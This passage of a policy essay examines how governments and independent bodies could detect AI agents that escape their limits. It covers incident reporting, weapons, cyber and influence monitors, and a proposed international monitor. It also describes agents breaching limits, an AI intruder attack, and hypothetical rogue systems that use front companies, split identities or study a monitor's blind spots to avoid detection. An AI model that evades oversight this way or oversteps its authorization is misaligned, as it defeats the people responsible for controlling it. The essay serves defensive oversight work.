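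As the law firms describe them, neither proposal would require anyone to report a shift in public opinion. That is probably right, because such a duty would be impossible to define and easy to abuse. A better rule for the persuasion-led route would require developers to test each new model for one-sided influence and report the results.

Use of the official US definition of a "control incident" remains voluntary until Congress acts. The definition fits the summer's cases better than California's law does, because it covers an agent that breaches its limits even if no one is injured. Lau and colleagues report that House members have formed an AI caucus that plans to respond rapidly to incidents, using its members' contacts in industry and the intelligence community. Those contacts may be quick, but they can't replace a duty to report.

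### Weapons inspectors, cyber responders and influence monitors

International bodies have monitored weapons for longer than they have monitored persuasion or cyber threats. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects declared nuclear sites, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspects chemical plants. The Biological Weapons Convention has no comparable body, although AI researchers discuss biological weapons most. Its members spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. The UN Secretary-General can also send experts to investigate an alleged biological attack, but only after it has taken place.

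These bodies were set up to monitor governments. National police and export officials would have to deal with an AI system's front company, and treaty inspectors would have no reason to visit unless the company's site had to be declared. Any country that detected a resulting outbreak could tell the World Health Organization, but the organization depends on governments to report promptly. The United States left it in January 2026.

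Cyber defenders can help one another more easily. The first computer emergency response team was set up in 1988, after a self-copying program disabled thousands of machines. Most countries now have such a team, and the teams routinely exchange technical traces of attacks, such as internet addresses and malicious files. They can do this without agreeing on who was responsible, which helps when the attacker is an unidentified AI agent. But other teams need the traces in a form they can use, and Anthropic published none after the GTG-1002 campaign.

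Influence monitoring is the weakest of the three, and in the United States it shrank in 2025. In February, Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, and CISA put staff who worked on election disinformation on leave. In April, Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the State Department office that had succeeded the Global Engagement Center, whose authority Congress had let lapse in December 2024. In August, the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that she would wind down the Foreign Malign Influence Center and move its core functions elsewhere in her office.

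American intelligence agencies still collect information about foreign governments, and companies such as OpenAI and Meta continue to publish reports on operations they remove. The government mainly lost the staff who combined such findings and warned other agencies, platforms or the public.

Supporters of the closures said the offices had encouraged platforms to censor Americans. Defenders replied that the offices tracked foreign governments and did not police opinions. Neither side was thinking of AI systems. Even at full strength, the offices would have been poorly suited to monitoring them, because their mandates covered foreign operations and a misaligned model might belong to an American company and talk mostly to Americans.

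France still has a specialist service, VIGINUM, which the government set up in 2021 under the prime minister's national security secretariat to detect foreign digital interference. Its staff analyse public posts and publish technical reports, including a 2025 study of 77 operations by a pro-Russian network called Storm-1516. A case falls within its remit only if foreign actors are involved, accounts spread the content artificially or automatically, the content is clearly inaccurate or misleading, and it could harm the nation's fundamental interests. These limits protect French political debate, but they would exclude any domestic AI system and any foreign one that persuaded people with accurate claims.

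The European Union's diplomatic service tracks foreign information operations and runs an alert system through which member states share findings, while the European Commission supervises platforms under the Digital Services Act. The act requires the largest platforms to assess each year whether their services endanger elections and public debate, whoever is behind the danger. It therefore covers an AI system with no foreign sponsor better than VIGINUM's mandate does, but an annual assessment is much too slow to serve as an alarm.

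### Signs outside everyone's mandate

Missing compute is the clearest example of a sign that nobody is required to watch for. No general rule requires cloud providers or their customers to compare the jobs that ran with the jobs the customer approved. A 2024 US proposal would have made cloud providers report foreign customers who trained large AI models, but President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025. Later that year, Somani and colleagues recommended that governments improve information sharing, including compute tracking, and consider making AI incident reports mandatory.

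Intelligence services have the skills to look for a hidden AI system, but their legal powers are meant for other targets. American agencies generally need a foreign target to conduct surveillance for intelligence purposes, and an AI system operating on its own in a Virginia data centre is not obviously a foreign power or anyone's agent. Police could investigate it as they would an unknown hacker, but usually only after a crime.

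AI security institutes have a suitable purpose but little power. *Signals in the Noise* reports that the early institutes in Britain, the United States and Japan cannot stop a company from releasing a model. Britain's institute tests models before release because developers let it, and according to the study no other independent body has achieved this level of access. Developers could withdraw that access, and the institute may hesitate to criticize companies it relies on. However, to its credit, it published an account of an incident in its own cyber testing a week after the last of the unsanctioned actions.

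Independent monitors can speak more freely but see less. The Loss of Control Observatory depends on what users choose to post. METR has seen non-public information from several companies by agreement. After the Hugging Face attack, it proposed that companies log every serious incident and let outside researchers investigate the worst. Those researchers could rerun the models, read full transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. That would be too slow to stop an attack in progress, but the findings could show whether a model had been trying to gain power or was only overreaching to finish a task, the distinction analysts most need for the next case.

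Aviation offers a model for reporting near misses. Since 1976 American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report safety problems confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate them. The aviation regulator usually waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. AI companies might be willing to report an agent's failed break-in if the report went to a technical body and could not be used to fine them. The protection would have to exclude companies that knowingly left a fault in place.

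### A body that combines the signals

*Signals in the Noise*, by Bollinger and colleagues, proposes the most detailed version of a joint monitor: an international body that would continuously track what advanced AI agents are doing and warn others when an agent departs from its authorized behaviour. It would not regulate companies or respond to emergencies. Governments, AI security institutes, universities, charities and individual investigators could contribute, so the body would not have to collect everything itself. It would use language models to sort large volumes of public data and leave the judgements to people.

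The proposal has precedents. The International Atomic Energy Agency supplements its inspections with public information, and disease surveillance combines reports from many hospitals and laboratories. A federated body would also be harder for one government to shut down than a single office, as the American closures of 2025 suggest.

Its main weakness is limited access to private data. The study's summary says that its three priority methods need no cooperation from AI developers or security agencies. But its table rates one of them, detecting unexpected connections or copies of an AI system, as low in feasibility without regulatory access to private data. Bollinger and colleagues think cloud and software companies are unlikely to share such data voluntarily. A body set up now would therefore see mostly public posts, code and documents, which are the traces a careful AI system could most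 easily avoid leaving.

The body would also miss much of the weapons-led and persuasion-led routes. The study's 12 traces don't include DNA orders, laboratory purchases, networks of linked social media accounts or changes in polls, although users' transcripts could reveal a manipulative chatbot. These are serious gaps for a monitor meant to combine signals, and filling them would mean collecting the most sensitive data.

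Bollinger and colleagues estimate the cost at $50 million over the first two to three years, or roughly $17 million to $25 million a year. The lower figure is about what the OpenAI Foundation granted for one wastewater programme. They want charitable foundations to provide most of the money, with limits on how much any one funder or region can contribute, and they would refuse money from AI companies, even through an intermediary. Their reasoning is sound, but foundations are not accountable to voters and can lose interest. Most foundations that fund AI safety are in the United States and Britain, so a body that relied on them might not watch AI systems elsewhere closely enough.

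The body would itself be an attractive target. A spy could steal its information about AI companies, and a misaligned system could examine its methods to find what it doesn't watch. The study proposes publishing the general approach but sharing detailed detection rules only with trusted specialists. This is a reasonable compromise, though it would prevent most of the volunteers from checking whether the rules work.

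Mission creep is a more serious objection than the study acknowledges. The study's list of possible targets already includes unusual financial activity and extremists trying to get hold of AI. It also advises the body to keep proving its value with findings that are useful for other purposes, because interest in loss of control may fade. A monitor under pressure to produce results will find criminals, protesters and careless employees long before it finds an AI system seeking power. A legal limit on what the body may collect and pass on would help, and so would a fixed date on which its authority ends unless governments renew it.

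Companies can get some of the benefit of a central database without building one. Suppose a bank and a cloud provider share 10 million customers, and each flags one in 1,000 as suspicious. Pooling their lists would expose almost 20,000 customers. If the flags were independent, only about ten innocent customers would appear on both lists, few enough to investigate properly. Private set intersection, a cryptographic technique, can find the matches without revealing the other names. But if each company would flag a real front company half the time, the comparison would find it only a quarter of the time. It would miss the front company entirely if the AI system used different identities for its bank and cloud accounts.

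This seems the better place to start, along with requiring developers to report control incidents before anyone is hurt. A wider monitor would be easier to justify once those reports showed how often agents escape their limits and which outside records would have revealed the escapes sooner.

Governments would also need to tell one another what they find. In September 2026 the United States announced an AI-incident channel with China. Such a channel could make governments less likely to mistake a rogue AI's attack for a foreign government's, as some players in the RAND exercise did, but each government can share only what it knows. During the week in July when nobody had connected Hugging Face's intruder to OpenAI's agents, an American official could have told Beijing only that the culprit was unknown.
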